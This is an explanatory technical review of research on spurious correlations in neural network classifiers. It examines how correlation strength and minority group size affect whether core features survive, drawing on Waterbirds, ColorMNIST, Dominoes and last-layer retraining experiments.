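# How the Strength of a Spurious Correlation and the Size of Minority Groups Affect Core Features

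## What is varied and what is measured

A neural network trained to classify labelled examples can use anything in the input that predicts the label, including features that don't determine it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives two examples of these spurious correlations. Most ImageNet photographs labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to certain hospitals. A *core feature*, such as the butterfly or the state of the lung, determines the label and continues to do so when the data change. A *spurious feature*, such as the flowers or the metal tokens, is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

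A network that relies on flowers will misclassify a butterfly on bare rock. Training may never have produced a usable representation of butterflies, or it may have produced one that the network's last layer weights less than flowers. The error alone doesn't show which fault is present, and only the second is easy to repair. Which one occurs depends partly on how reliable the shortcut, here the flowers, was during training. Since about 2020, researchers have been raising that reliability step by step, up to the point where the shortcut never fails, to see whether the core feature, here the butterfly, fades gradually or disappears at a particular point.

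### The Waterbirds dataset

The most common test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing dataset and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl (albatrosses, gulls, mallards) are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on land and water, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a reliable score.

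Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, with sizes as listed in *Mind the GAP* (2024):

| Bird | Background | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 |

The training set therefore has 4,795 images, of which 240 are in the two *minority groups*, where bird and background do not match. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four group sizes but assign 3,498 to waterbirds on water and 56 to landbirds on water. This is a mistake, because Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, name waterbirds on land as the smallest group.

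The single figure of 95% also doesn't show that a land background predicts the type of bird better than a water background does. This difference arises because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. According to the composition table in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), 98.4% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, but only 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird.

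### Correlation strength, minority share and minority count

Write ρ for the *correlation strength*, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and m = 1 − ρ for the *minority share*. Waterbirds has ρ = 95% and m = 5%. A training set of N examples contains mN minority examples. If N stays fixed, nobody can change the share without changing the count:

| ρ | m | Minority examples if N = 4,795 |
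|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2,398 |
| 90% | 10% | 480 |
| 95% | 5% | 240 |
| 99% | 1% | 48 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Most published sweeps move down a table like this one, so they don't show whether the proportion of counterexamples or their absolute number matters. In some, N also changes between settings, as in *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023), which raises ρ from 50% to 99% on two text datasets.

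Notation varies between papers. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses λ for the majority share, while *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses it for the minority share, so λ = 0.9 in the first paper and λ = 0.1 in the second both mean ρ = 90%. Other papers use ratios. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) uses n matching examples for every mismatched one, with n from 1 to 8, so m = 1/(n + 1) and ρ is at most 89%. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) reports minority-to-majority ratios between 0.5% and 5%, which are small enough to be nearly the same as m. All values below are given in ρ and m.

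The value of ρ that means "no correlation" also varies. With two balanced classes it is 50%, since a background chosen by coin toss matches the label half the time. It is 20% in the ColorMNIST dataset that Kirichenko and colleagues use, where handwritten digits are grouped into five classes, each with its own favoured colour. In that dataset, ρ = 50% is a substantial correlation, because the favoured colour appears in half of a class's examples and each of the other four colours in an eighth. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses features with ten possible values, so no correlation is 10%. Unbalanced classes also change this value. If 77% of birds were landbirds and 77% of backgrounds were land, chosen independently, bird and background would still match about 65% of the time.

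### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is nearly useless for this purpose, because a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images distributed like the Waterbirds training set. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately, usually a minority group.

LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that a predictor that outputs the spurious feature scores 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Random guessing between two classes would score about 50% in every group. A worst-group accuracy near zero is therefore evidence that the network follows the spurious feature, not just that it has learned too little about birds. A score of 60% is harder to interpret, because it could result from either partial reliance on the background or having learned too little about birds.

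The score also has to be measured on new images. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including those in minority groups, but only 60.0% of test images in the worst group. Networks of this size can memorise 56 exceptions without learning anything from them that helps classify new images.

### Last-layer retraining and decoded accuracy

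The second measurement estimates how much information about the core feature the network's internal representation contains, regardless of the network's own answers. The usual method is *last-layer retraining* on balanced data, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced under the name deep feature reweighting (DFR).

1. Train the whole network on the original, unbalanced data by *standard training* (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), which minimises the average loss over the training set with no correction for groups.
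2. Throw away the final linear layer and freeze everything below it. The frozen part turns each image into a list of numbers, the representation.
3. Take held-out data and balance the groups: keep every example of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set yields 133 images per group, 532 in all.
4. Compute the representations of these images and rescale each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance.
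5. Fit a logistic regression from representation to label. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, which helps because the images are few compared with the coordinates. Half of the validation data serves to choose the strength of the penalty.
6. Repeat the fit ten times on different balanced subsets, average the weights, and score the result on the test set.

In the balanced set from step 3, the background does not predict the bird, so a classifier that does well on it must be using the bird itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested rival explanations for why the method improves worst-group accuracy and found that better group balance in the held-out set accounts for most of the gain. When the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, retraining did not improve on the original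 network.

Kirichenko and colleagues offered the retraining procedure mainly as a way to repair networks. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used it to measure the quality of a representation, which they define as how accurately one can decode the core feature from it (*decoded accuracy*). Decoded accuracy responds to different things than worst-group accuracy does. When Kirichenko and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation on Waterbirds, with the data fixed at ρ = 95%, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. A difference in worst-group accuracy between two papers may therefore come entirely from the training recipe rather than from ρ.

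Variants of the measurement are not interchangeable. Hermann and Lampinen also fit a linear classifier to a frozen network, but at several layers, and in one of their architectures the score of an untrained network falls with each layer towards the output. Qiu and colleagues refit the classifier after every pass through the data and report a "decoded core correlation", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. By their formula, the undecoded version of this quantity is twice the mean group accuracy minus one, although they describe it as exactly the mean group accuracy. A correlation of 0.95 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 97.5%, and a correlation of 0 to 50%.

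### Three reference points

A decoded accuracy of 92% means little by itself. It needs a ceiling and two floors.

The ceiling is the best accuracy achievable without the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues obtain it by training and testing the same architecture on images with the spurious part removed. It is rarely 100%, because some tasks are hard and, as Hill and colleagues note, some Waterbirds labels are wrong.

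One floor is the accuracy a linear classifier reaches on the features of an untrained network. It can be surprisingly high because random weights do not destroy the information in the input. On images of large letters composed of small letters, Hermann and Lampinen could decode either letter with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, compared with 4.3% by guessing. Accuracy above chance therefore does not show that the network learned anything in training. For a network that starts from ImageNet weights, the fair comparison is with the pretrained network before it is trained on the new data. This floor can be very high, such as 88.7% on Waterbirds.

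The other lower baseline is a network trained only on the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, froze it, and refitted its last layer to tell 7s from 9s, which gave 92.5% accuracy. The network had not been trained on 7s and 9s, but the strokes and curves it had learned from 0s and 1s also help distinguish them. When the second task was to tell cars from trucks, accuracy was 61.4%.

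With these in place, we can distinguish three states of the core feature. It is *present but unused* when decoded accuracy is near the ceiling but the network's own predictions follow the spurious feature. It is *degraded* when decoded accuracy is clearly below the ceiling but above that of a network never trained on the core feature. It is *absent* when decoded accuracy is no better than that of an untrained network or of one trained only on the spurious feature. An absent feature may still be partly decodable, but training on it has had no detectable effect. The states are easier to tell apart when the gap between floor and ceiling is large, as it is for cars and trucks. For 7s and 9s, the gap covers only the last few points of accuracy, so "degraded" and "absent" are easy to confuse.

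### What would count as a threshold

A *threshold* here is a narrow range of m in which the outcome changes far more than it does over other ranges of m with the same ratio between their endpoints. The definition uses ratios because the choice of axis can create or hide a threshold.

Raising ρ from 95% to 99.5% cuts the minority share m tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that means going from 240 counterexamples to 24. Raising ρ from 50% to 95% also cuts m tenfold, but takes up ten times as much of the ρ axis. If accuracy fell by ten points with every tenfold cut in m, plotting it against m on a logarithmic scale would give a straight line with no threshold. Plotted against ρ, the same numbers would stay almost flat and then drop sharply just before 100%.

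Qiu and colleagues report that the time a network needs to learn the core feature is fairly insensitive to the correlation until a threshold of ρ = 80%, after which it rises notably. In their idealised analysis, once the network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature is multiplied by 4ρ(1 − ρ). If training time grew as the inverse of that factor, it would be 1.6 times the uncorrelated value at 80%, 2.8 times at 90% and 25 times at 99%. This curve has no threshold at 80%, yet plotted against ρ it would look much like the one they describe. The threshold may still be real, and they give reasons why one might exist, but a bend in a plot against ρ is weak evidence for it.

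A logarithmic axis can also distort the results. A quantity that falls in direct proportion to m will appear to drop sharply as m goes from 50% to 5%, then level off. The logarithmic axis is still the better default at strong correlations, because only the counterexamples allow training to separate the two features there, so losing nine in ten of them should count as a large change.

A logarithmic axis cannot show m = 0, so a perfect correlation has to be a separate condition, and any sweep that includes it must jump there from some nonzero share. Kirichenko and colleagues go from ρ = 99.5% to 100% on ColorMNIST, and from 99% to 100% on two-part images that show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. If the core feature survives at 99% and is gone at 100%, the change may have happened at m = 0.5%, at 0.01%, or only when no counterexamples were left.

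## Small image networks trained from scratch

### Coloured digits

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the most direct sweep of ρ, covering almost the whole range from no correlation to a perfect one. They used ColorMNIST, a version of the 60,000 MNIST training digits in which each pair of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) forms a class with a favoured colour. They coloured a tenth of the digits without regard to class and used these to refit the last layer. The test digits also have random colours. They trained a small network, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, from random weights for five epochs.

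That leaves 54,000 training images in 25 groups, 20 of them minority groups. The counts below assume that the counterexamples are divided evenly among those 20. Accuracies are worst-group accuracies, given as means and standard deviations over three runs.

| ρ | m | Counterexamples | Per minority group | Network's own predictions | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no correlation) | 80% | 43,200 | 2,160 | 94.5 ± 1.0 | not reported |
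| 80% | 20% | 10,800 | 540 | 85.1 ± 2.2 | 93.8 ± 0.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 5,400 | 270 | 66.0 ± 7.2 | 92.6 ± 0.7 |
| 95% | 5% | 2,700 | 135 | 40.8 ± 3.6 | 91.6 ± 0.8 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 270 | 13 or 14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 80.4 ± 1.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 77.3 ± 1.3 |

As m falls, the network stops using the digit long before the digit becomes hard to decode. Between m = 20% and m = 5%, the accuracy of the network's own predictions falls by 44 points, while decoded accuracy falls by only 2. Between m = 5% and m = 0.5%, the network's accuracy falls to zero and decoded accuracy falls by 11 points. Removing the last 270 counterexamples lowers decoded accuracy by another 3 points.

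Decoded accuracy falls by about 1 point per halving of m from 20% to 5%, and by an average of 3.4 points per halving from 5% to 0.5%. It falls only 3.1 points more over the eight halvings from 270 counterexamples to one and the final step to none. About two thirds of the total loss therefore occurs between m = 5% and m = 0.5%. The sweep has no measurements inside that range, so it cannot distinguish a threshold, such as a sudden drop at m = 1%, from an even slope. The collapse in use can be explained without a threshold. Use was already falling by 19 and then 25 points per halving, and at the latter rate it would reach zero near m = 1.6%.

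The results lack a matching ceiling and floor, which matter most for interpreting the last two rows. Kirichenko and colleagues did not refit the network trained without a correlation, so the best available ceiling is the 94.5% it scored with its original last layer. They also give no floor for this task from an untrained network or one trained on colour alone. Guessing among five classes gives 20%, but untrained convolutional layers can preserve a lot of information about shape, as Hermann and Lampinen found in their experiments with letters. If an untrained network of this size reached 77% with a refitted last layer, the digit would be absent at ρ = 100% and nearly absent at 99.5%, but if it reached 50%, the digit would be degraded at both. The gap between the last two rows is about three times its standard error, so the 270 counterexamples probably left some trace in the representation.

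Training is also short, at five passes through the data. At ρ = 99.5%, only about one batch of 32 images in six contains a counterexample, and counterexamples make up 1,350 of the 270,000 image presentations. Since a network learns the core feature more slowly as m shrinks, the drop after m = 5% may mark the point where five passes are no longer enough, and longer training might move that point.

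### How colour takes over the representation

The five-colour task comes from *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), which examined the representation without refitting anything. With standard training at ρ = 99.5%, its network scored 0.0% on the worst group and 20.1% on average. A classifier that used only colour would score 0% and 20%, because one test image in five has the colour of its class. The zeros in the table above probably reflect the same reliance on colour.

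They used two kinds of measure. The *alignment loss* is the average distance between the representations of two images that have the same class and different colours:

L(g, g′) = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all x in group g and x′ in group g′

Here f(x) is the output of the last hidden layer. If the network ignored colour, the loss would be small. The second kind of measure estimates mutual information, which is how much information the representation contains about the class and, separately, about the colour.

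As ρ rises, the alignment loss rises, and the representation carries more information about colour and less about the class. Worst-group accuracy drops substantially when the representation carries a lot of information about colour, especially when it carries more about colour than about the class. This happens even when information about the class is still high, which is the "present but unused" state measured in a different way. Zhang and colleagues show these trends only as curves, which locate the change no more precisely than the retraining results do.

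The digit class can be decoded accurately even when colour dominates the representation. In their plots at ρ = 95%, a two-dimensional map of the representation groups the images largely by colour. At the same ρ, in a very similar network, Kirichenko and colleagues could decode the digit class with 91.6% accuracy in the worst group. These results are compatible because a distance adds up differences in every direction, whereas a linear classifier can ignore the directions that encode colour.

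The alignment loss does not reliably show whether a network keeps the core feature, because pulling images of the same class together can also pull different classes together. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds to minimise the alignment loss directly, the loss was 0.216, compared with 0.602 for their own method. Information about the type of bird also fell, and average accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 82.3%.

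They do prove that a low alignment loss limits the damage. For each class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·C₁·L + C₂·√(8 ln(G/δ)/n)

where L is the largest alignment loss between groups of that class, G is the number of groups in the class and n is the size of the smallest. B bounds the weights of the last layer, C₁ bounds how fast the loss function can change, and C₂ is the largest value the loss can take. The gap on the left can never exceed C₂, so the inequality says nothing once the square root passes 1. With G = 5 and δ = 5%, that happens when n falls below 37, which in the 54,000-image version means m below about 1.4%. The guarantee therefore runs out inside the range where decoded accuracy falls, but this is a limit of the proof and not evidence of a change in the network.

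Their comparison of training methods includes group DRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, which uses group labels during training to minimise the worst group's loss. At ρ = 99.5%, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.5 ± 4.5%, and the method of Zhang and colleagues, given the true colour labels, reached 80.6 ± 2.8%. Both are close to the 80.4% that last-layer retraining gives after standard training. Much of the 14-point shortfall from the uncorrelated network therefore probably comes from how little a network can learn from 270 counterexamples, even when a method gives them extra weight. The comparison is loose, though, because retraining had thousands of balanced held-out images to fit the last layer and the other two methods did not.

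### Digits stacked on harder pictures

Networks learn colour easily, and digits are not much harder. To widen the gap in difficulty between the spurious and core features, Kirichenko and colleagues used two-part images called "Dominoes". The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half determines the label. The bottom half shows either a 7 or a 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). The top half agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, from random weights for 500 passes through the training data.

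At ρ = 100%, the network scored 0% in the worst group on all three pairs. One way to check whether the network learned the core feature is to black out the top half of the test images and see whether accuracy recovers. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this can mislead, because a black square has few white pixels and so looks more like a 1 than a 0. The network's predictions may still depend on the top half. Refitting the last layer on balanced data avoids this problem.

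After the refit, worst-group accuracy at ρ = 95% and 99% almost matched the ceiling for all three pairs. At 100%, the answer depends on the pair, as a comparison with the control, the network trained only on 0s and 1s, shows:

| Pair | Control, never trained on the core feature | Decoded accuracy at ρ = 100% | State of the core feature at ρ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 92.5% | 99% | Present but unused |
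| MNIST-Fashion | 92.1% | About the same as the control | Absent |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 61.4% | About the same as the control | Absent |

The control network, which was never trained on clothing, gets 92.1% on MNIST-Fashion, so a similar score is not evidence that training on coats and dresses taught a network anything about them. Without this control, MNIST-Fashion looks like a success, and Kirichenko and colleagues present it as one in their main text, where they group it with MNIST-MNIST because retraining gives high accuracy on both. The control scores much lower on cars and trucks, so the verdict of "absent" is firmer there.

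On MNIST-CIFAR, the core feature goes from nearly intact at ρ = 99% to absent at ρ = 100%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images each of cars and trucks. If each appears once and a fifth are held out, 8,000 remain, of which 80 are counterexamples at ρ = 99%. On that estimate, 80 counterexamples, and perhaps fewer, were enough to keep the core feature nearly intact, while 270 coloured digits were not enough to keep decoded accuracy near its ceiling. Training time may explain the difference, because 500 passes over 80 counterexamples give 40,000 presentations, about thirty times as many as five passes over 270. This is only a guess, since the networks, learning rates and numbers of classes also differ.

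### Simplicity bias at perfect correlation

The digit-and-vehicle images come from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to fit the simplest feature that predicts the label. Shah and colleagues tested only ρ = 100% on images, and they looked only at the networks' outputs.

The test replaces one half of an image with the same half of another image, chosen at random, which breaks the link between that half and the label. Swapping the digits scrambled the outputs across the two classes, while swapping the vehicles hardly changed their distribution. Four standard architectures behaved this way. The vehicles were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% when it had to classify them without the digits.

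Shah and colleagues concluded that networks can rely exclusively on the simplest feature and remain invariant to the complex ones. Kirichenko and colleagues say that networks still learn core features, "contrary to recent findings", and cite Shah's paper among those findings. Later in the paper they say that the results do not conflict. This is the better reading, because a test of outputs alone can't distinguish an unused feature from a missing one. At ρ = 100%, the networks still represented the difference between 7s and 9s, although they didn't use it. The difference between cars and trucks was missing as well as unused, because retraining recovered nothing beyond what the control gave. Shah and colleagues did not test networks at 99%, where those of Kirichenko and colleagues did represent the vehicles.

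They also prove a result about a representation, using data in which two coordinates each predict the label perfectly and the rest are noise. A single cut separates the classes on the simple coordinate. The second coordinate, the "slab", needs two cuts because one class lies between two parts of the other class. After a few steps of gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the simple coordinate exceed those on the slab by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and the slab weights stay close to their random starting values. These weights produce the hidden layer, so the slab feature is absent from it in the sense used here, at least for this network and this short training run.

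In one of their experiments, on synthetic data, the simple feature is not perfectly reliable. A simple coordinate predicts the label 95% of the time, and many complex coordinates, each with seven alternating bands, predict it perfectly. Fully connected networks scored 94–95% on new data, which is what the simple coordinate alone allows, and a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Their accuracy fell to chance when the simple coordinate was scrambled. The same networks reached 100% when it was removed.

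This looks much worse than Dominoes at ρ = 95%, but the exceptions differ. In a tenth of the examples, the simple coordinate falls in a narrow neutral band where it carries no information about the label, so a guess is right half the time. Unlike the digit in a Dominoes counterexample, it never strongly indicates the wrong label. The networks classified 98–99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they had memorised most of the exceptions. Shah and colleagues did not try to decode the complex features from the hidden layers, so it is unknown how well those layers represented them.

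Perfect correlation doesn't always lead to exclusive reliance on the spurious feature either. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a coloured patch of 2 × 2 pixels in the corner of each digit image, always red for 0s and green for 1s and 2s. They swapped the colours at test time, so a network that followed only the patch would have scored 0%. Their two-layer networks scored 66.6% or 86%, depending on the training algorithm. These digits are easy to tell apart, which may be why the networks did not rely on the patch alone.

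### The same correlation with other training recipes

The Dominoes result at ρ = 99% is the best evidence that a core feature can survive a nearly perfect correlation. It did not hold up when Vasudeva and colleagues ran MNIST-CIFAR with larger networks and different settings. They compared two training algorithms. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs:

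| Network and algorithm | Own predictions, ρ = 95% | Decoded, ρ = 95% | Own predictions, ρ = 99% | Decoded, ρ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.8% | 71.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 14.2% | 84.7% | 0.2% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, SGD | 0.2% | 59.3% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-34, Adam | 9.6% | 82.7% | 0.1% | 69.1% |

With SGD at ρ = 99%, both networks score at or below the 61.4% of the control, which was never trained on vehicles. The comparison is rough because the spread between runs is large (7 to 9 points) and the control was a ResNet-20. But by this standard, the core feature is absent or nearly absent at a correlation where Kirichenko and colleagues found it nearly intact. ResNet-34 with SGD is no better than the control even at ρ = 95%. With Adam, the feature is degraded at both correlations.

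Cutting m from 5% to 1% lowers the score by 10 to 14 points in every row. Switching from SGD to Adam at a fixed ρ raises it by 11 to 23 points, at least as much as lowering ρ from 99% to 95%. The training recipe therefore matters about as much as the correlation, and any value of ρ at which the core feature "disappears" is specific to a recipe.

Vasudeva and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of the training algorithm by analysing a small network on data with two informative directions. They show that plain gradient descent ends up using only one direction, which gives a straight boundary between the classes. A simplified Adam uses both, because it uses only the sign of each gradient, so a weak gradient towards the harder feature moves the weights as far as a strong gradient towards the easier one.

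The choice of algorithm can't explain the conflict with the earlier result, because Kirichenko and colleagues also used SGD. But their learning rate was ten times higher, and their weight decay (a penalty on large weights) was a hundred times stronger. They also trained for the full 500 passes, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues stopped earlier if training had converged.

The learning rate is the difference with the most evidence behind it. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) held m fixed and varied the learning rate. On coloured digits with m = 2.5%, the best and worst rates differed in accuracy on uncorrelated test data by about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. On a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR with m = 10%, the accuracy of a ResNet-18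 ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. At higher rates, individual units in the last hidden layer also responded more selectively to the true class, so the change was not confined to the final layer. The study did not measure decoded accuracy, so it is unknown whether a higher rate would have raised it for the vehicles at ρ = 99%.

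Their explanation starts from a network that already follows the spurious feature. Suppose that training multiplies its outputs by a factor k, which a large learning rate does quickly. A counterexample that the network gets wrong by a margin β then has a loss of about kβ, while a matching example that it gets right by a margin α has a loss of about e^(−αk). The ratio of the total losses is

counterexamples : matching examples ≈ [m/(1 − m)] · kβ · e^(αk)

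As k grows, the few counterexamples come to dominate the loss, as if training had given them more weight. An increase of about 2.3 in αk makes up for a tenfold cut in m, since e^2.3 ≈ 10. On this account, a better recipe can move the point where the core feature fades closer to a perfect correlation. The mechanism stops working when no counterexamples remain, because at m = 0 the ratio is zero whatever the value of k.

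Decoded accuracy may also be low when a feature is present but mixed with another. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that the last hidden layer of networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR mixes digit and vehicle information. On a score that rises as the output becomes less dependent on the digit, standard training gets 69.9% and last-layer retraining gets 81.6%. The retrained classifier still relies partly on the digit, even though the digit is useless in the balanced data, and adding another fully connected layer before the refit helps only slightly. Some of the loss between ρ = 95% and 99% could therefore come from vehicle information that is still in the representation but that a linear classifier can't separate from the digit.

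## Pretrained networks trained with no minority examples

People usually start training an image classifier from a pretrained network rather than from random weights. The network has typically learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and they continue training it on their own data (fine-tuning). It may already represent the core feature before fine-tuning. If the feature is decodable after fine-tuning without counterexamples, the network may have learned it during fine-tuning or kept it from pretraining.

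### Waterbirds from balanced to perfectly correlated

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on three versions of Waterbirds. To reach ρ = 100% they deleted the minority groups, about 240 images. To reach 50% they replaced as few backgrounds as possible. The size of the training set therefore hardly changes across the sweep. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey, and trained a fourth network only on birds against grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

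| Training images | m | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 50% | 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| ρ = 95% | 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| ρ = 100% | 0 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | no background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On ordinary images, accuracy falls by 18 points as m drops from 50% to 5%, and by another 35 points from 5% to zero. The sweep has no settings between 5% and zero, so it is unclear whether the second fall is sudden. On grey, accuracy stays within one point.

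Like the blacked-out digits, a grey background could push the network towards one class. But that would lower accuracy on the other class, and here even the worse class scores 94%. A bias of this kind can hide a core feature, but it can't produce a high score in both classes. The test also suits this network for another reason. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its score for a class is roughly a sum:

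score(whole image) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

Taking the background away therefore leaves the bird's contribution nearly intact.

The last row of the table shows that worst-group accuracy can fall even without a spurious correlation. The network trained on grey had no backgrounds in its training images, so it could not have learned to rely on them. Its accuracy still drops 20 points on ordinary images, probably because the scenery is unfamiliar, and ends up close to that of the network trained at ρ = 95%.

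Differences in training recipe can matter more than removing all the minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues' lowest score at ρ = 95% was 24.1%. The recipe that produced it apparently differs from the one used here only in running for 100 epochs instead of 50, yet the network here scored higher without any minority examples.

They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. On ordinary images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.2% at ρ = 50% to 77.4% at ρ = 95% and 36.1% at ρ = 100%. When they removed the bird, it was 93.6%, 93.1% and 92.7%, respectively.

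At ρ = 100%, the bird and background tasks have the same training set, because bird and background agree in every image. On a mismatched test image, any answer is right for one task and wrong for the other. Worst-group accuracies of 38.4% for birds and 36.1% for backgrounds therefore imply that the network's prediction follows the bird in about 38% of one mismatched group and 64% of the other. These figures are approximate, since the two scores come from separate training runs. Still, this network represents the bird and uses it in roughly half of the conflicts, whereas the digit networks scored 0% at perfect correlation.

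### Four benchmarks without their minority groups

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the deletion on three more datasets:

- CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. The label is whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 1% of the training set.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The label is whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction.
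- CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions certain identities, such as a gender or a religion.

For the images they used the pretrained ResNet-50. For the texts they used BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with the source of the balanced data for the refit in the heading:

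| Dataset | Own predictions, minorities kept | Own predictions, minorities deleted | Decoded, kept (validation data) | Decoded, kept (training data) | Decoded, deleted (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 31.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 21.7% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 66.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 8.4% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

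In the deleted condition, Kirichenko and colleagues withheld minority examples when training the lower layers, but included them in the balanced data used to refit the last layer. The experiment therefore tests whether the lower layers need minority examples. It doesn't show that a whole classifier can do without them.

Neither "kept" column is a perfect comparison for the last column. The validation column uses different examples and a different number of them. On Waterbirds, the smallest group has 133 validation images but 56 training images, which puts the deleted condition at a disadvantage. On MultiNLI, the deleted condition has the advantage, because the smallest group has 1,521 training examples and 613 validation examples. CelebA's training set has the same mix of groups as its validation set but is several times larger, which may be why the network trained without blond men appears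 to do slightly better.

The other "kept" column uses the same kind of training data, but the lower layers have already been fitted to that data. Kirichenko and colleagues show that, as a result, the representations of minority images used in the refit no longer resemble those of new minority images. This probably explains why deleting the minorities seems to improve decoded accuracy by 8 points on both CelebA and CivilComments. The validation column is the better comparison, and against it deletion lowers decoded accuracy by 3.0 points on Waterbirds, 1.7 on MultiNLI and 3.6 on CivilComments, but does not lower it on CelebA.

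### What deletion leaves in the training data

Deleting the minority groups makes the correlation perfect only on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted blond men but kept women who aren't blond, who make up 44% of the original data, compared with 14% for blond women. Gender cannot separate these two groups of women, so the network still has to learn hair colour, the core feature, to fit the training set. If m is the share of examples that break the pairing of women with blond hair and men with other hair, it is about 45% both before and after the deletion.

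MultiNLI is similar. The deleted groups are presumably the non-contradictions with negation words, which make up 1.7% of the training data. In the remaining data, every pair with a negation word is a contradiction, but only about one pair in eighteen contains such a word. For all other pairs, the network has to use the meaning of the sentences, so it is unsurprising that its own accuracy doesn't change.

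CivilComments is the most drastic case. The deletion leaves only toxic comments that mention an identity and non-toxic comments that don't. Based on the group sizes Kirichenko and colleagues list, this removes 38% of the data and raises ρ from 62% to 100%. Because most comments are non-toxic and most mention no identity, ρ would be about 58% even with no correlation, so the deletion turns a very weak correlation into a perfect one. The network's own worst-group accuracy falls to 8.4%, while decoded accuracy falls by only a few points.

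*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows why it matters what a network must learn to classify the remaining data. In one experiment, Du paired pictures of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs with two handwritten digits. One digit always appeared with an automobile or a cat, and the other with a truck or a dog. The picture determined the label. The digit could therefore separate automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs, but not vehicles from animals.

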